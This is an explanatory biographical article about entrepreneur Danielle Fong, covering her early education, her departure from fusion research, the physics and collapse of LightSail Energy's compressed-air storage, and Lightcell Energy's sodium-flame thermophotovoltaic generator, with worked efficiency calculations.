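# Danielle Fong: education, LightSail Energy, Lightcell Energy and AI commentary

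## Education, the move from fusion to energy storage, and press recognition

Danielle Fong (born 1987) is a Canadian scientist and entrepreneur who co-founded LightSail Energy and founded Lightcell Energy. LightSail set out to store electricity by compressing air. It raised about $70 million and closed in 2018 without bringing a storage product to market. Lightcell, founded in 2022, is developing a generator that makes electricity from the light of burning fuel. Fong was known as a prodigy before starting either company, and much of the early press about LightSail emphasized that reputation.

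### From grade 7 to Princeton

Fong grew up in Dartmouth, Nova Scotia, and left school in grade 7. In *Unlocking energy* (2017), a Dalhousie University alumni profile, she recalls deciding that schools did more to contain and indoctrinate children than to help them learn, and noticing "that the doors were unlocked". Within a year, at 12, she had enrolled at Dalhousie, in nearby Halifax. *Physicists Give Renewable Energy the Silicon Valley Treatment* (Popkin, 2014) mentions that she took a few programming classes along the way.

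Fong graduated in 2005, at 17, with first-class combined honours in physics and computer science and a university medal. That autumn she began a doctorate at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, a US government fusion laboratory that Princeton University runs.

A plasma is a gas so hot that electrons have come loose from their atoms. Fusion, the process that powers the Sun, releases energy when light nuclei such as those of hydrogen merge. At temperatures of many millions of degrees, they can collide hard enough to do so. On Earth, researchers usually hold the plasma with magnetic fields, since contact with a solid wall would cool it. In most designs for a power plant, the heat from fusion would boil water and the steam would drive a turbine, much as in a coal plant. *Nuclear Fusion* (2012), a post on the University of California, San Diego, physics blog Do the Math, gave a common view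 that the goal was still decades away after more than 60 years of work.

Fong stayed about two years and most likely left in the last weeks of 2007. The Nova Scotia Museum's *Danielle Fong* gives 2007 as the year of departure, and other accounts give her age as 20, which she reached on 30 October 2007. In *Meet the 27-year-old inventor backed by Bill Gates and Peter Thiel* (McCue, 2014), Fong remembers that Facebook had just raised money at a valuation of $15 billion, which was Microsoft's investment of late October 2007. A speaker biography from the EG Conference describes Fong as both dropping out and "taking leave", so the departure may have begun as a formal leave, but she did not go back to finish. Berkowitz (2012) writes that Fong founded a company at 19, which is too early because LightSail dates from 2008 at the earliest.

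### Why Fong gave up on fusion

The fullest explanation comes from the summer of 2011, when a writer for Dalhousie asked why the doctorate had stopped. Fong (2011), in *Interview with a Plasma Physics Ph.D Dropout Turned Energy Entrepreneur*, admitted to a temperament better suited to independent work, and then gave an argument about cost. It runs like this:

1. A fusion reactor is a source of heat. Its attraction is that the fuel costs almost nothing, whereas the owner of a coal plant has to keep buying coal.
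2. Nobody knows, even in principle, how to build a fusion reactor that does not wear out quickly.
3. A plant that uses up its reactors is in effect burning them, so the cost of the reactor belongs on the fuel bill.
4. Fusion reactors are extremely expensive machines and pulverised coal is cheap, so heat from coal will probably cost much less.

Fong's argument covers only the price of heat, which is just part of the price of electricity. A plant also needs a turbine, a generator, a cooling system, a grid connection and staff. If H is the cost of a unit of heat, e is the fraction of that heat the plant turns into electricity, and R is the cost of everything else per unit of electricity, then a unit of electricity costs H/e + R. To conclude that coal power is cheaper because coal heat is cheaper, Fong has to assume that e and R are about the same for both kinds of plant.

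As a made-up example, suppose a coal plant makes electricity for 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, spending 3 cents on heat and 3 on everything else. A fusion plant with free fuel and a free reactor that never wore out would still spend 3 cents on everything else. Fusion could therefore save at most half the cost, and if reactor wear cost more than 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, fusion power would be more expensive than coal power.

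The assumption is reasonable for a fusion plant that boils water, but weaker for designs without a turbine. Helion, an American fusion company, intends to draw electricity directly from the plasma as it pushes back against a magnetic field. If that works, R could fall considerably.

The claim about wear has a solid physical basis. Most fusion projects plan to use a reaction that joins two heavy forms of hydrogen, in which fast neutrons carry away about four fifths of the energy. Magnetic fields do not stop these neutrons, so they hit the reactor's inner wall, weaken it and make it radioactive. Operators would therefore have to replace parts of the wall. In 2011 nobody could know how often they would have to do this or what it would cost, because nobody had run a fusion power plant. Fong gave no figures and conceded that there might be solutions that "certainly weren't known".

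Fong compared fusion with the price a plant pays for coal. That price excludes the damage from smoke, mercury and carbon dioxide, which she had vividly described a few sentences earlier. A high enough charge for that damage could reverse the result.

Many people with money and training have since bet on fusion. The anonymous plasma physicist who wrote Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022) put the chance of getting fusion before 2035 at 80 percent. According to *Nuclear Fusion Power* (2026), about 30 newer start-ups had raised some $9 billion by May 2026, and a few had signed contracts to sell electricity from reactors they had not yet built. None of this settles Fong's point about what the electricity would cost.

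In the interview with McCue, Fong explained the turn to energy storage, which does not follow from the argument that coal beats fusion. Fong had asked people in the fusion programme why the world could not simply use renewable energy, given how far its cost had fallen. They answered that nobody could store the energy economically, so fusion was necessary. Fong concluded that storage was a much simpler problem than fusion and that somebody should solve it. An online biography that Popkin quotes emphasises timing instead, describing fusion as "the power source of the far future" and Fong as worried about the near future. The three explanations are compatible, but all of them date from after the move to storage, when Fong had a storage company to promote.

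Funding also influenced Fong's move away from fusion. She saw professors spend most of their time chasing grants, and guessed to McCue that even the most senior raised less than $1 million a year. Facebook's $15 billion, she said, was more than the whole fusion programme had. The comparison is loose, because $15 billion was the company's total value implied by Microsoft's purchase of 1.6 percent for $240 million, not cash in hand. Her worry about depending on government was reasonable, though. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *The DOE's view of the future of Princeton's fusion-energy lab* (2008) reports that in May 2008, a few months after Fong left, a federal official came to the Princeton laboratory to explain why the Department of Energy was shutting down a major fusion experiment there while it was still under construction.

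Fong planned to get rich first and pay for the right research afterwards. She considered Wall Street, decided that traders there did not understand what they were trading, and went to California instead. Popkin reports that Fong slept on couches in Berkeley and tried and failed to start about half a dozen companies. After roughly nine months, she was working on energy again.

### Why a grid needs storage

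Electricity grid operators have to match supply to demand from second to second. They can adjust coal, gas and diesel plants by burning more or less fuel, but they can't make the wind blow harder. While wind and solar supply a small share of the power, other plants cover the gaps. As that share grows, solar panels start to produce more electricity than is needed on sunny afternoons, so operators switch panels off, but after sunset they still need nearly as many fuel-burning plants as before. Energy storage takes in electricity when it is plentiful and returns it later. In the interview with McCue, Fong's example of a customer was a hotel chain with properties on islands that had good sun and wind but ran on expensive diesel.

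Every store loses something along the way. Round-trip efficiency is the share of the electricity put into a store that comes back out as electricity:

round-trip efficiency = electricity out ÷ electricity in

LightSail aimed for a round-trip efficiency of 70 percent, meaning that its system would return 70 kilowatt-hours for every 100 put in. In January 2014, Popkin quoted Fong as saying that the team was still "inching toward" that target.

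Losses raise the cost of each kilowatt-hour sold. If the owner of a store buys electricity at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, each kilowatt-hour sold costs 4.3 cents at 70 percent efficiency and 6 cents at 50 percent, before the cost of equipment. But when the store uses surplus electricity that is nearly free, losses cost little and the price and lifetime of the equipment matter more, so a cheap store can be more economical than a more efficient one. Fong preferred air to batteries for this kind of reason. Good batteries worked, but they wore out quickly and cost too much, while compressed air "could be really cheap".

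### Lists, prizes and talks

When asked in that 2011 interview about her greatest accomplishment, Fong said she was proud of the work at LightSail but added, "it's not an achievement yet!" She named dropping out of junior high school and graduate school as her proudest moments. Within months, magazines were writing about her dropping out and the promise of her work, though they didn't always include her caution.

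The first recognition came from *Forbes*, which published its original 30 Under 30 on 19 December 2011 as the list for 2012, with Fong in the energy category. *Forbes* had asked readers and industry experts questions such as "Who will you be working for in 20 years?", according to a trade notice from that week, AltEnergyMag's *Forbes "30 Under 30" recognizes four wind energy leaders* (2011). A company without a product can do well on that question because it is about prospects. The odds were also better than the title suggests, because there were 12 such lists. Reporters cut thousands of nominations to 360 people, according to Evwind's *Forbes "30 Under 30" recognizes four wind energy leaders*.

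Some biographies credit Fong with a second *Forbes* listing, in 2013, including *Danielle Fong*, a page from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. *Forbes* published another list on 17 December 2012, but its front page, *30 Under 30* (2012), names no energy honourees, and the biography that TEDxCERN used in 2014 mentions only one listing. The second listing is best treated as unconfirmed. It could easily be a mistake, since the first list carried the year after its publication and *Time* ran its own "30 under 30" in 2013.

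The most closely vetted award was the TR35, the annual list of 35 innovators under 35 from *Technology Review*, the magazine of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Outside judges and the magazine's editors chose the 35 from more than 250 submissions. The magazine's announcement, *MIT's Technology Review Reveals the 2012 TR35* (2012), dated 21 August, lists Fong as one of five people in the energy group. The accompanying profile, which a blog reposted as *Making clean energy pay off by storing it as squeezed air* (2012), opens with the technology rather than Fong's childhood. It makes a conditional claim, that Fong "could make clean energy significantly more practical".

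In the first week of December 2013, *Time* included Fong among 30 people under 30 who were changing the world. In a two-sentence entry, *Time* mentioned the doctorate Fong began at 17 and credited LightSail with a system that "could solve" the problem of hours without wind or sunlight. The entry contained no measurements.

On 24 September 2014 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, held its second TEDxCERN conference. CERN (2014) had announced Fong as one of about 15 speakers. The organisers' introduction, TEDxCERN's *Danielle Fong*, cites her *Forbes* listing as a credential. The rest mentions the two times she dropped out and says that air storage "may be the missing link" in a green grid.

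According to the Foresight Institute's biography, Fong was one of 18 speakers at Google's Solve for X conference in 2013, gave two talks before the United Nations and appeared on a Goldman Sachs list of 100 builders and innovators. The San Francisco magazine 7x7 put her in its "Hot 20" in October 2013, and in 7x7's *Social Club* she explained how cheap storage would let ordinary people produce their own power.

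Some of the coverage was mostly about Fong as a prodigy. Berkowitz spends most of a short piece on her entering college at 12 and later having "ditched Princeton", and one sentence on what LightSail was working on. The Nova Scotia Museum's page starts with square roots at the age of three, then says that precocity is not the reason for including Fong. The reason it gives is an idea with "the potential to change the entire world", which is again a forecast. The Dalhousie profile of 19 December 2017, published the year before LightSail closed, described Fong as on the verge of something historic. It credited her with having "theorized and then proved" the method but gave no efficiency figure.

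Fong answered reporters' questions about results directly. Popkin reported in the American Physical Society's newspaper that the Department of Energy had declined to fund the idea and that the 70 percent target had not yet been reached, and quoted Fong as saying "we don't have a product yet". At the end of 2014, six years after LightSail was founded, McCue opened an article by noting that it still had no product. When McCue asked for a date, Fong said LightSail was about a year from piloting its energy storage and two years from selling it.

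## LightSail Energy: how compressed-air storage worked, and why the company closed

### From a scooter to the grid

LightSail grew out of a question someone asked Fong about how far a person could drive on the electricity from a garage roof covered in solar panels. She calculated that an ordinary car would not get far enough for a daily commute, then thought of running a vehicle on compressed air.

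Fong had recently started at a software company where Steve Crane was helping out. Crane had trained as a geophysicist and then worked in 3D graphics and entertainment. Fong told McCue that a week into her job, Crane asked what she really wanted to do. He joined her full time, became chief executive and paid for the first work with money that Fong says came from selling a house. Edwin Berlin, an electrical engineer, became the third founder and chief technology officer. The team built its first prototype in Berlin's garage from scrap and parts bought on eBay.

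The first planned product was a city scooter. It needed a large tank because, Fong wrote, air at 300 times atmospheric pressure releases only half a percent as much energy as the same volume of petrol. Crane found room for a tank ten times the usual size, and the scooter ran for more than 120 miles in a computer simulation of New York traffic.

When the founders pitched a vehicle to the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, a partner asked whether the same machinery could serve the electricity grid. They came back two weeks later with a business plan, and the firm invested $15 million in 2009. A bulky tank matters much less on the grid because power plants don't move, as Greentech Media's *LightSail Shifts From Compressed Air Car to Grid Storage* (2011) noted.

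Sources disagree about when LightSail began. Dalhousie University's *Charting the course* gives 2008, while Bergstein (2015), in *The Energy Startup Conundrum*, gives 2009. Fong dates the scooter design to two weeks after she became an adult under American law, presumably meaning her 21st birthday, in October 2008. The most likely explanation is that some writers count from the founders' first work and others from the first large investment.

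### Why compressing air wastes energy

Air heats up when a piston compresses it. The compression is adiabatic if no heat leaves the air, and isothermal if heat leaves as fast as the compression produces it, which keeps the air at its starting temperature.

Take one mole of air, about 29 grams, at 300 K (27 °C), and compress it to 200 atmospheres, roughly the pressure LightSail used. For an ideal gas with constant heat capacity, one adiabatic stage gives:

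- final temperature = 300 × 200^(2/7) ≈ 1,360 K
- work needed = (7/2) × R × (1,360 − 300) ≈ 31 kJ

Here R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. Isothermal compression to the same pressure needs much less work:

- work needed = R × 300 × ln(200) ≈ 13 kJ

Storing air at 1,360 K is impractical, so suppose the hot air cools to 300 K in its tank. It is then in the same state as the air from the isothermal process and can return at most 13 kJ of the 31 kJ put in, so at least 57 percent of the work is lost.

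Even that requires heat during expansion, because air cools as it expands. Without it, the same formulas give a return of only about 7 kJ, or 22 percent. In Greentech Media's *LightSail Energy Could Make Compressed Air Grid Scale Storage Work*, Crane quoted a similar "10 percent or 20 percent" for earlier systems.

Real machines avoid the worst of this by compressing in stages and cooling the air between them. In the same idealised example, with equal pressure ratios and full cooling after each stage:

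| Compression to 200 atmospheres | Peak temperature | Work per mole | Most that can come back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One adiabatic stage | 1,360 K | 31 kJ | 43% |
| Two stages | 640 K | 20 kJ | 67% |
| Five stages | 410 K | 15 kJ | 86% |
| Isothermal | 300 K | 13 kJ | 100% |

Staging therefore removes most of the theoretical loss, but it takes a lot of equipment. Fong said conventional systems needed five or six stages for compression, the same number for expansion, and heat exchangers between them. Much of LightSail's case was that its system could work with two stages, using the same cylinders for both compression and expansion.

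### Water mist and carbon-fibre tanks

LightSail's system was supposed to work like this:

1. An electric motor drives a piston that compresses air while nozzles spray a cool water mist into the cylinder. The water takes up most of the heat.
2. The warm water goes into an insulated container and the compressed air into a pressure tank.
3. To generate electricity, the air returns through the cylinders along with a mist of the warm water. The water gives back its heat, which keeps the air from chilling and losing pressure. The air pushes the piston, and the motor runs as a generator.

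This is near-isothermal compression. Water can hold about 3,300 times as much heat as the same volume of air at ordinary pressure, and Fong estimated that the mist would reduce a temperature rise of 800 degrees to about 20. In the example above, limiting the rise to that level takes about 160 grams of water per mole of air, more than five times the air's weight. Before compression, the water takes up less than 1 percent as much space as the air. But water hardly shrinks under pressure, so by the end of a second stage the water would take up more than half as much space as the air, even if the machine removed the first stage's water before the second began.

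That helps explain the scepticism Fong described to Bergstein. People had told her that the water would break the compressor, that it would not absorb heat fast enough, and that she would not be able to separate it from the air afterwards.

Lane, a patent attorney, explains in *Storage in the Mist* that LightSail's machine injects just enough mist to absorb the heat of each piston stroke. The air then bubbles through a body of water, leaving its heat there, before going to the tank. Lane counted at least 52 LightSail patents and published applications. The founders applied in February 2010 for one of the main patents, *Compressed air energy storage system utilizing two-phase flow to facilitate heat exchange* (Fong, Crane and Berlin, 2014).

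The idea of spraying water into a compressor predates LightSail. Wesoff (2016), in *LightSail Energy Storage and the Failure of the Founder Narrative*, cites a 2002 paper on it by Mike Coney and colleagues, and says LightSail later hired Coney as a consultant. One of Wesoff's anonymous sources said Coney had reached a pressure ratio of 30 to 1, compared with 15 to 1 in LightSail's high-pressure stage. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LightSail, because its stage was designed to take in air that another stage had already compressed.

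LightSail also departed from earlier designs by storing its air in tanks above ground. The only two commercial plants running at the time, Huntorf in Germany (1978) and McIntosh in Alabama (1991), stored air in underground caverns and burned natural gas to reheat it. The need for a cavern limits where anyone can build such a plant. Tanks can go almost anywhere, but each extra hour of storage means buying more of them. LightSail wound its tanks from carbon fibre, which costs more per pound than steel, but Fong estimated that it was two to three times cheaper for the same strength.

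### How efficient was it?

In 2011 the team tested a modified natural-gas compressor with a target of more than 80 percent "thermal efficiency", and Fong reported meeting or beating every technical target. Crane later claimed over 90 percent "thermodynamic efficiency", by which he meant that 90 percent of the power driving the piston ended up in storage.

That 90 percent figure covers only compression and leaves out losses in the motor. If expansion were equally efficient, the round trip would return 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, of the energy before electrical losses. LightSail's round-trip target of 70 percent required about 84 percent efficiency each way, with all losses included.

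Wesoff's sources gave much lower efficiency figures. They said the high-pressure stage had reached at best 70 percent in one direction, or 50 percent for the round trip, and that adding the missing low-pressure stage would bring the whole system below 50 percent. In March 2016, Fong wrote on Twitter that efficiency was rising by a couple of percent every couple of months.

All these numbers come from LightSail or from employees, consultants and investors. A pilot at the University of California, San Diego, designed to deliver 200 kilowatts and store 800 kilowatt-hours, might have provided an outside check. Energize Innovation's *Isothermal Compressed Air Energy Storage with Solar and Load Forecasting Integration*, a California grant record, lists the project as terminated because LightSail had closed its storage division. Nobody had started work on it, and the state had paid nothing.

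### The money runs out

In November 2012 LightSail raised $37.3 million. Greentech Media's *LightSail Gets $37.5M from Thiel, Khosla and Gates* reports that Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, led the round and that Bill Gates and Innovacorp, Nova Scotia's venture capital agency, took part. The French energy company Total also invested. By the end of 2015 LightSail had raised about $70 million in all, a figure Greentech Media later put at about $80 million.

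LightSail had expected to ship a product in 2013, but in early 2012 the team gave up on converting an off-the-shelf gas compressor and started designing its own machine. Fong told Bergstein that development had taken about twice as long as planned. She also said that $70 million was not much for this kind of work, since an established manufacturer might spend more than $100 million developing a better gas turbine.

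Innovacorp invested 2 million Canadian dollars on the understanding that LightSail would build a demonstration plant in Nova Scotia. In July 2014 the energy minister presented the project at a former paper mill in Brooklyn, Queens County. According to the Government of Nova Scotia's *Province Highlights Wind Storage Technology In Queens County* (2014), LightSail was to store surplus power from a nearby 3.6-megawatt wind project, whose turbines were due to be in place by the summer of 2016. The storage project never materialised, and the Halifax Examiner's *The Donkin coal mine and the end of the world* (2017) had warned in March 2017 that it might not.

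The company had meanwhile turned to selling its tanks to the natural-gas industry. Thiel had argued that most companies do better with a single product, and Fong had answered with the example of Standard Oil, which made money from several parts of the oil business. In 2015 she told an industry conference that the investors wanted LightSail to concentrate on tanks "for the time being". Existing investors put $6 million into the tank work, while the company slowed its storage work and laid people off. By May 2016 its staff had fallen from about 60 to about 15.

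Fong's public statements about tank sales are inconsistent. Wesoff reports that she spoke of selling tanks in a 2014 talk. That December she told McCue that the tanks were about a year from being commercial. In December 2015 she told Bergstein that LightSail was already selling them "with a healthy profit", and in March 2016 she announced on Twitter that it was shipping its first tank product.

In December 2017 Crane confirmed to Greentech Media that LightSail had run out of cash and was "kind of in hibernation". He said the compressor had run for hundreds of hours and the tanks had been through months of field trials, and that both were ready to commercialise but lacked funding. In March 2018 Entrevestor's *Innovacorp Loses $2M on LightSail* reported that the company had shut down and that Innovacorp would write off its whole investment.

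### The dispute over management

Wesoff interviewed or corresponded with more than ten current and former employees, consultants and investors, all anonymous. He argues that the investors were so taken with the story of a brilliant young dropout that they undervalued experience. One source recalled the belief that "experience is a honey trap" and that a breakthrough needed a naive perspective. Wesoff also makes specific accusations, which Fong answered in a 2022 blog post, *Long overdue updates RE*.

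| Charge reported by Wesoff | Fong's reply |
| --- | --- |
| Fong received $225,000 a year and came in about one day a week. | She had earned less than the other executives until a board member proposed equal pay and everyone agreed. She does not address her attendance. |
| The company lent her money for a Tesla. | Banks would not lend to her without a credit score. Her co-founders approved the loan, and she repaid it ahead of schedule. |
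| She flew first class to conferences. | She flew to a single conference, in coach and at her own expense. |
| The company spent money on perks such as free lunches and kombucha on tap. | She does not deny the perks but regards the complaint as petty. |
| In seven years the team built only the high-pressure stage. | The team first built a small low-pressure stage to prove the physics, then the high-pressure stage because its physics was less explored. The full-size low-pressure stage was in development when the company changed course. |

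The spending charges matter least, whether or not they are true. A salary of $225,000 is about 0.3% of $70 million. Greentech Media's report on the hibernation repeats several of the charges, but it draws on Wesoff's article, so it does not independently confirm them.

The slow engineering and the optimistic public claims are more serious. Fong insists in her reply that the technology works, but she does not address the efficiency figures or the accusation about tank sales.

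The history of SustainX, a rival from New Hampshire, makes it hard to blame LightSail's closure on management alone. SustainX also sprayed water into its cylinders, according to CleanTechnica's *New Compressed Air Storage Deals Fatal Blow To Zombie Lies* (2013), and received $5.4 million from the Department of Energy, which never funded LightSail. It got further than LightSail, completing a system that Power Magazine's *First Megawatt-Scale Isothermal CAES Completion* describes as megawatt-scale. But in 2015 it also gave up on above-ground storage and merged with General Compression, a company that used salt caverns. According to Greentech Media's *LightSail’s Secret Plan to Slash the Costs of Compressed Air Energy Storage*, LightSail thought SustainX's problem was the cost of steel tanks, and that carbon fibre would solve it.

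### Oil prices, licensing and the press

In Fong's account, investors abandoned energy technology after oil prices collapsed in 2014. Khosla Ventures then directed the company towards tanks, a decision she supported, but later chose to license the tank designs instead of manufacturing the tanks. She believes this choice "essentially killed the company".

Cheap oil could certainly have hurt LightSail, because the company hoped to undercut diesel generators on islands and cheaper diesel made its product less attractive. The price of oil fell closer to fourfold than the sixfold Fong remembers, but the drop was still very large. Venture funds also have deadlines. Fong told Dalhousie University that energy hardware takes about eight years to reach the market, while early investors expect to get their money out within ten. But LightSail had already missed its 2013 launch date before oil prices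 fell and money became scarce.

SustainX's retreat in early 2015 fits the timing of this explanation, but the expense of tanks could explain it equally well. Hydrostor, a Canadian company, gives Fong's view some support. In 2022, with energy prices high again, it raised $250 million from Goldman Sachs for compressed-air storage. But Hydrostor keeps its air in rock caverns and uses standard compressors and turbines, so the investment was not a return to the tanks and specially designed machine that set LightSail apart.

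It is unclear whether making the tanks in-house would have saved the company, as neither Wesoff's source nor Crane supplied sales figures. The source told Wesoff that composite tanks were a decades-old technology, that established firms had large fleets and service networks, and that gas companies were unlikely to switch to a newcomer. But Crane reported interest from California's hydrogen industry.

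Fong also blames Wesoff's article for ending the company's chances of raising more money, and she disputes how he gathered his interviews. The article may well have deterred later investors, but it cannot have caused the turn away from storage, because it appeared in May 2016, after the move to tanks and two rounds of layoffs.

### Could tanks of air ever have paid?

CleanTechnica welcomed LightSail's 2012 funding in *Entire Cities Could Run on Compressed Air* (2012). In the same site's *Compressed Air Storage Redux* (2024), energy strategist Michael Barnard argued that neither the physics nor the economics ever worked. He said that compressing air to 200 atmospheres is mature technology with little left to improve, and that LightSail's tanks and compressors cost more than the energy was worth.

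The article's physics is unreliable. Barnard writes that compressing a tonne of air to 200 atmospheres takes about 2.35 megawatt-hours, but the formulas above give about 0.3 megawatt-hours even for a single adiabatic stage, and 0.13 for isothermal compression.

Barnard also misjudges Hydrostor, whose compressed air pushes water from a cavern up to a surface reservoir. The weight of the water keeps the air at a steady pressure. The system can store more energy than the raised water holds, contrary to Barnard's conclusion, because the air leaves the cavern at high pressure and then expands. At 600 metres deep, where the pressure is about 60 atmospheres, isothermal expansion would yield about four times the energy of the raised water. Hydrostor's claim to need about a fifth as much water as pumped hydro is therefore plausible.

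Crane's economic objection is much stronger, although he gives no tank prices. He estimates that each kilowatt-hour needed about 50 litres of tank, so the San Diego pilot would have needed 40,000 litres, roughly the capacity of a road tanker. If an owner earned 10 cents a day from each kilowatt-hour of capacity, or about $37 a year, equipment at California's target cost of $200 per kilowatt-hour would pay for itself in five or six years. At $1,000 per kilowatt-hour, it would take 27 years. Maintenance would lengthen both periods.

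Engineers are still working on tank storage at this pressure. Keep Energy Systems' *Flexitanker final project report* (2026) describes a system the British company has built that stores air at about 230 times atmospheric pressure, using converted truck engines as compressors and keeping the heat in a bed of iron ore. The company's simulations show a possible round-trip efficiency of 52 percent, and it hopes eventually to reach 65 percent. Both figures are below the 70 percent LightSail was targeting a decade earlier, which makes the figures from Wesoff's sources easier to believe.

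LightSail also had to compete with batteries. Charles Baxter, Innovacorp's vice-president of investment, said after the closure that other storage technologies had moved ahead and that "lithium ion batteries have progressed more". In about 2012, Crane, citing a Sandia Labs study of systems lasting four to eight hours, put compressed air at $1,470 per kilowatt and batteries at $2,000 or more. A fall of just over a quarter in the cost of the cheapest batteries would have closed that gap, and lithium-ion batteries became several times cheaper over the following years, while LightSail was still trying to finish its first product.

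Hydrostor targets sites that need many hours of storage, where a cavern can hold a lot of air and batteries are least competitive. But the company claims a round-trip efficiency of only about 60 percent, and its fundraising does not prove that its plants will be profitable.

Fong has since come to agree with the critics in part. In The Deep View's *An Engine Powered By Light* (2024), she still defended the water-spray compressor and said that the technology had sold for much less than it could have. But she called the grid a very hard first market for a start-up, and said that compressed air was not the long-term answer to energy storage except in special cases, such as buildings that can also use the heat. She now favours fuels such as hydrogen for storing energy over very long periods.

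## Lightcell Energy: making electricity from the light of burning fuel and sodium

Fong started Lightcell Energy in 2022 with Steve Crane, her co-founder at LightSail, and Jon Mapel, an electrical engineer who had worked on solar concentrators and lighting. On its website, Lightcell lists Fong as chief executive, Crane as chief operating officer and Mapel as chief of development.

In the 2022 blog post responding to the charges about LightSail, Fong promised to try energy storage again, with "vastly higher energy and power density" and perhaps for use in vehicles and aircraft. Energy density is how much energy a given volume or weight holds, and power density is how fast a machine of a given size or weight can deliver it.

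Fuel has a much higher energy density than compressed air or batteries. Fong told The Deep View that petrol holds about 70 times as much energy per kilogram as a lithium-ion battery. But small engines are heavy and noisy, and she put their efficiency in everyday use at around 10 percent. She thought fuel cells, which make electricity from fuel without burning it, were too heavy, expensive and short-lived.

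According to Saturday Startups' *A novel engine powered by light*, Fong's idea of using light came from a fireworks display she watched in Portland on 4 July 2020. She wondered how bright a firework could get, and found that sodium flares emit nearly all their light in one shade of yellow. A solar cell made for that shade could convert the light to electricity very efficiently.

### How the device works

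Lightcell's design has no pistons or turbine, though it would probably need fans. It is supposed to work like this:

1. Fuel burns inside a transparent tube along with a little table salt. The fuel can be hydrogen, natural gas, propane, petrol or almost anything else that burns as a gas.
2. The heat vaporises the salt and frees sodium atoms. Each has a single, loosely held outer electron, which collisions in the flame push to a higher energy. Within nanoseconds the electron drops back and the atom emits a photon, a particle of light, with a wavelength of about 589 nanometres and an energy of about 2.1 electronvolts.
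3. The yellow light passes through the tube wall and across a gap to the photovoltaic cells around it, which turn it into electricity.
4. "Hot mirrors" around the tube let visible light through but reflect infrared back inside, where it helps to keep the flame hot.
5. A ceramic heat exchanger uses the exhaust to preheat the incoming air and fuel. Lightcell expects it to recover about 90 percent of the exhaust heat. Its channels wiggle so that light cannot escape straight through them.
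6. As the exhaust cools, sodium and chlorine recombine into salt. The molten salt creeps along the ceramic back towards the flame, much as wax climbs a candle wick.

The sodium glows much more brightly at higher temperatures. Fong told The Deep View that its brightness rises as e^(−2.1 eV/kT), where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. By this formula, heating the flame from 2,000 K to 2,400 K makes the sodium about 7.6 times brighter. Adding more sodium helps less because sodium absorbs its own light. Above a certain concentration, increasing the sodium tenfold only about triples the light.

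### Why one colour wastes less energy

Lightcell's device is a kind of thermophotovoltaic generator, which uses photovoltaic cells to turn light from a hot source into electricity. In most such generators, the source is a solid that glows in a wide range of colours.

That is a problem because every photovoltaic cell has a bandgap, the minimum photon energy it can convert. Physics World's *Squeezing more out of solar power* explains that photons below the bandgap cannot excite the electrons that carry the current. A photon above the bandgap usually excites only one electron, and the surplus energy turns into heat. In a cell with a bandgap of 1 electronvolt (eV), a 0.8 eV photon produces no current and a 1.5 eV photon loses a third of its energy. If every photon carries 2.1 eV and the bandgap is 1.9 eV, the loss is only about a tenth. Fong estimated a roughly similar match for her cells, which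 use a material from the top layer of spacecraft solar cells. More energy is lost because a cell's voltage is always lower than its bandgap would suggest.

Such a cell would get almost no usable light from an ordinary glowing solid, which at 2,000 K radiates only about 0.2 percent of its energy in photons above 2.1 electronvolts. Other thermophotovoltaic generators therefore use cells with much lower bandgaps.

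Some engineers narrow the range of colours by changing the surface of the solid instead. Stauffer, in *Making Electricity with Photovoltaics*, describes a material from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with billions of tiny pits, which radiates mainly the wavelengths the photovoltaic cells can use. Mesodyne, a company whose founders did their doctorates at MIT, uses a similar approach in a product called LightCell, which has no connection with Fong's company. According to Argonne National Laboratory, Mesodyne's generator burns propane to heat a patterned crystal and produces between 1 and 100 watts.

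### How efficient could it be?

Fong uses "wire-to-wire efficiency" for the round-trip efficiency of storing electricity as a fuel such as hydrogen. She explained the term in January 2025, after curl-up (2025), in *Lightcell*, had posted the company's website to the technology forum Hacker News. If 80 percent of the electricity ends up as energy in hydrogen, and the generator turns 50 percent of that back into electricity, then

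wire-to-wire efficiency = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40 percent

which is Lightcell's target. The sum leaves out the energy needed to compress the hydrogen.

The company's target energy density is 500 watt-hours per litre. Forum users worked out that this probably came from multiplying the energy density of compressed hydrogen, about 1,250 watt-hours per litre, by 40 percent, and Fong confirmed it. But 40 percent can't be both the generator's efficiency and the wire-to-wire efficiency. Only the generator's efficiency affects how much electricity a litre of hydrogen yields. At 50 percent, as in Fong's example, a litre yields 625 watt-hours. At 40 percent, a litre yields 500, but wire-to-wire efficiency falls to 32 percent. Neither yield counts the volume of the tank wall or the generator.

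The generator's efficiency is its fuel-to-light efficiency multiplied by its light-to-electricity efficiency. Fong gave The Deep View three scenarios: 60 percent at each step gives 36 percent overall, 70 percent gives 49 percent, and 80 percent gives 64 percent. To meet the 40 percent wire-to-wire target, each step would have to be about 71 percent efficient, making the generator about 50 percent efficient.

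Fong said the team had tested cells at 60 percent efficiency and hoped for 70 to 80 percent with brighter light and some tuning. That is believable, because cells that convert laser light have reached about 70 percent. The first step, turning fuel into light, is much less certain. Fong expected to exceed 50 percent and thought 60 to 70 percent feasible before selling a product, but her evidence came from other devices. Sodium flares burning in open air turn about 30 percent of their energy into light. High-pressure sodium lamps radiate more than half of theirs, but they run on electricity and so don't lose heat through an exhaust.

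According to CleanTechnica's *Combustion’s Last Stand Could Come In The Form Of A Solid-State Engine*, Lightcell claims an efficiency of 70 to 80 percent from fuel to electricity. That appears to be the efficiency of one step mistaken for that of the whole process, since even Fong's most optimistic scenario gives 64 percent.

Other thermophotovoltaic generators have lower measured efficiencies. In a 2022 experiment, researchers at MIT and the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory got about 41 percent from cells facing an emitter at 2,400 °C. An electric heater kept the emitter hot, so the figure excludes losses from burning fuel. CleanTechnica gives 13 percent for Mesodyne's fuel-burning generator, about a quarter of what Lightcell needs.

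### Objections on Hacker News

Many of the forum users compared Lightcell with batteries, which return 80 to 90 percent of the electricity put in. At 40 percent efficiency, Lightcell would need 2.5 kilowatt-hours of input for each one it returned, compared with about 1.2 for a battery. The comparison matters less when storage has to last for months. One user pointed out that hydrogen stores in salt caverns on the Texas coast each hold around 100 gigawatt-hours of chemical energy. At 40 percent efficiency, one site could return 40 gigawatt-hours of electricity, a sizeable fraction of the capacity of all the batteries in the world in 2023.
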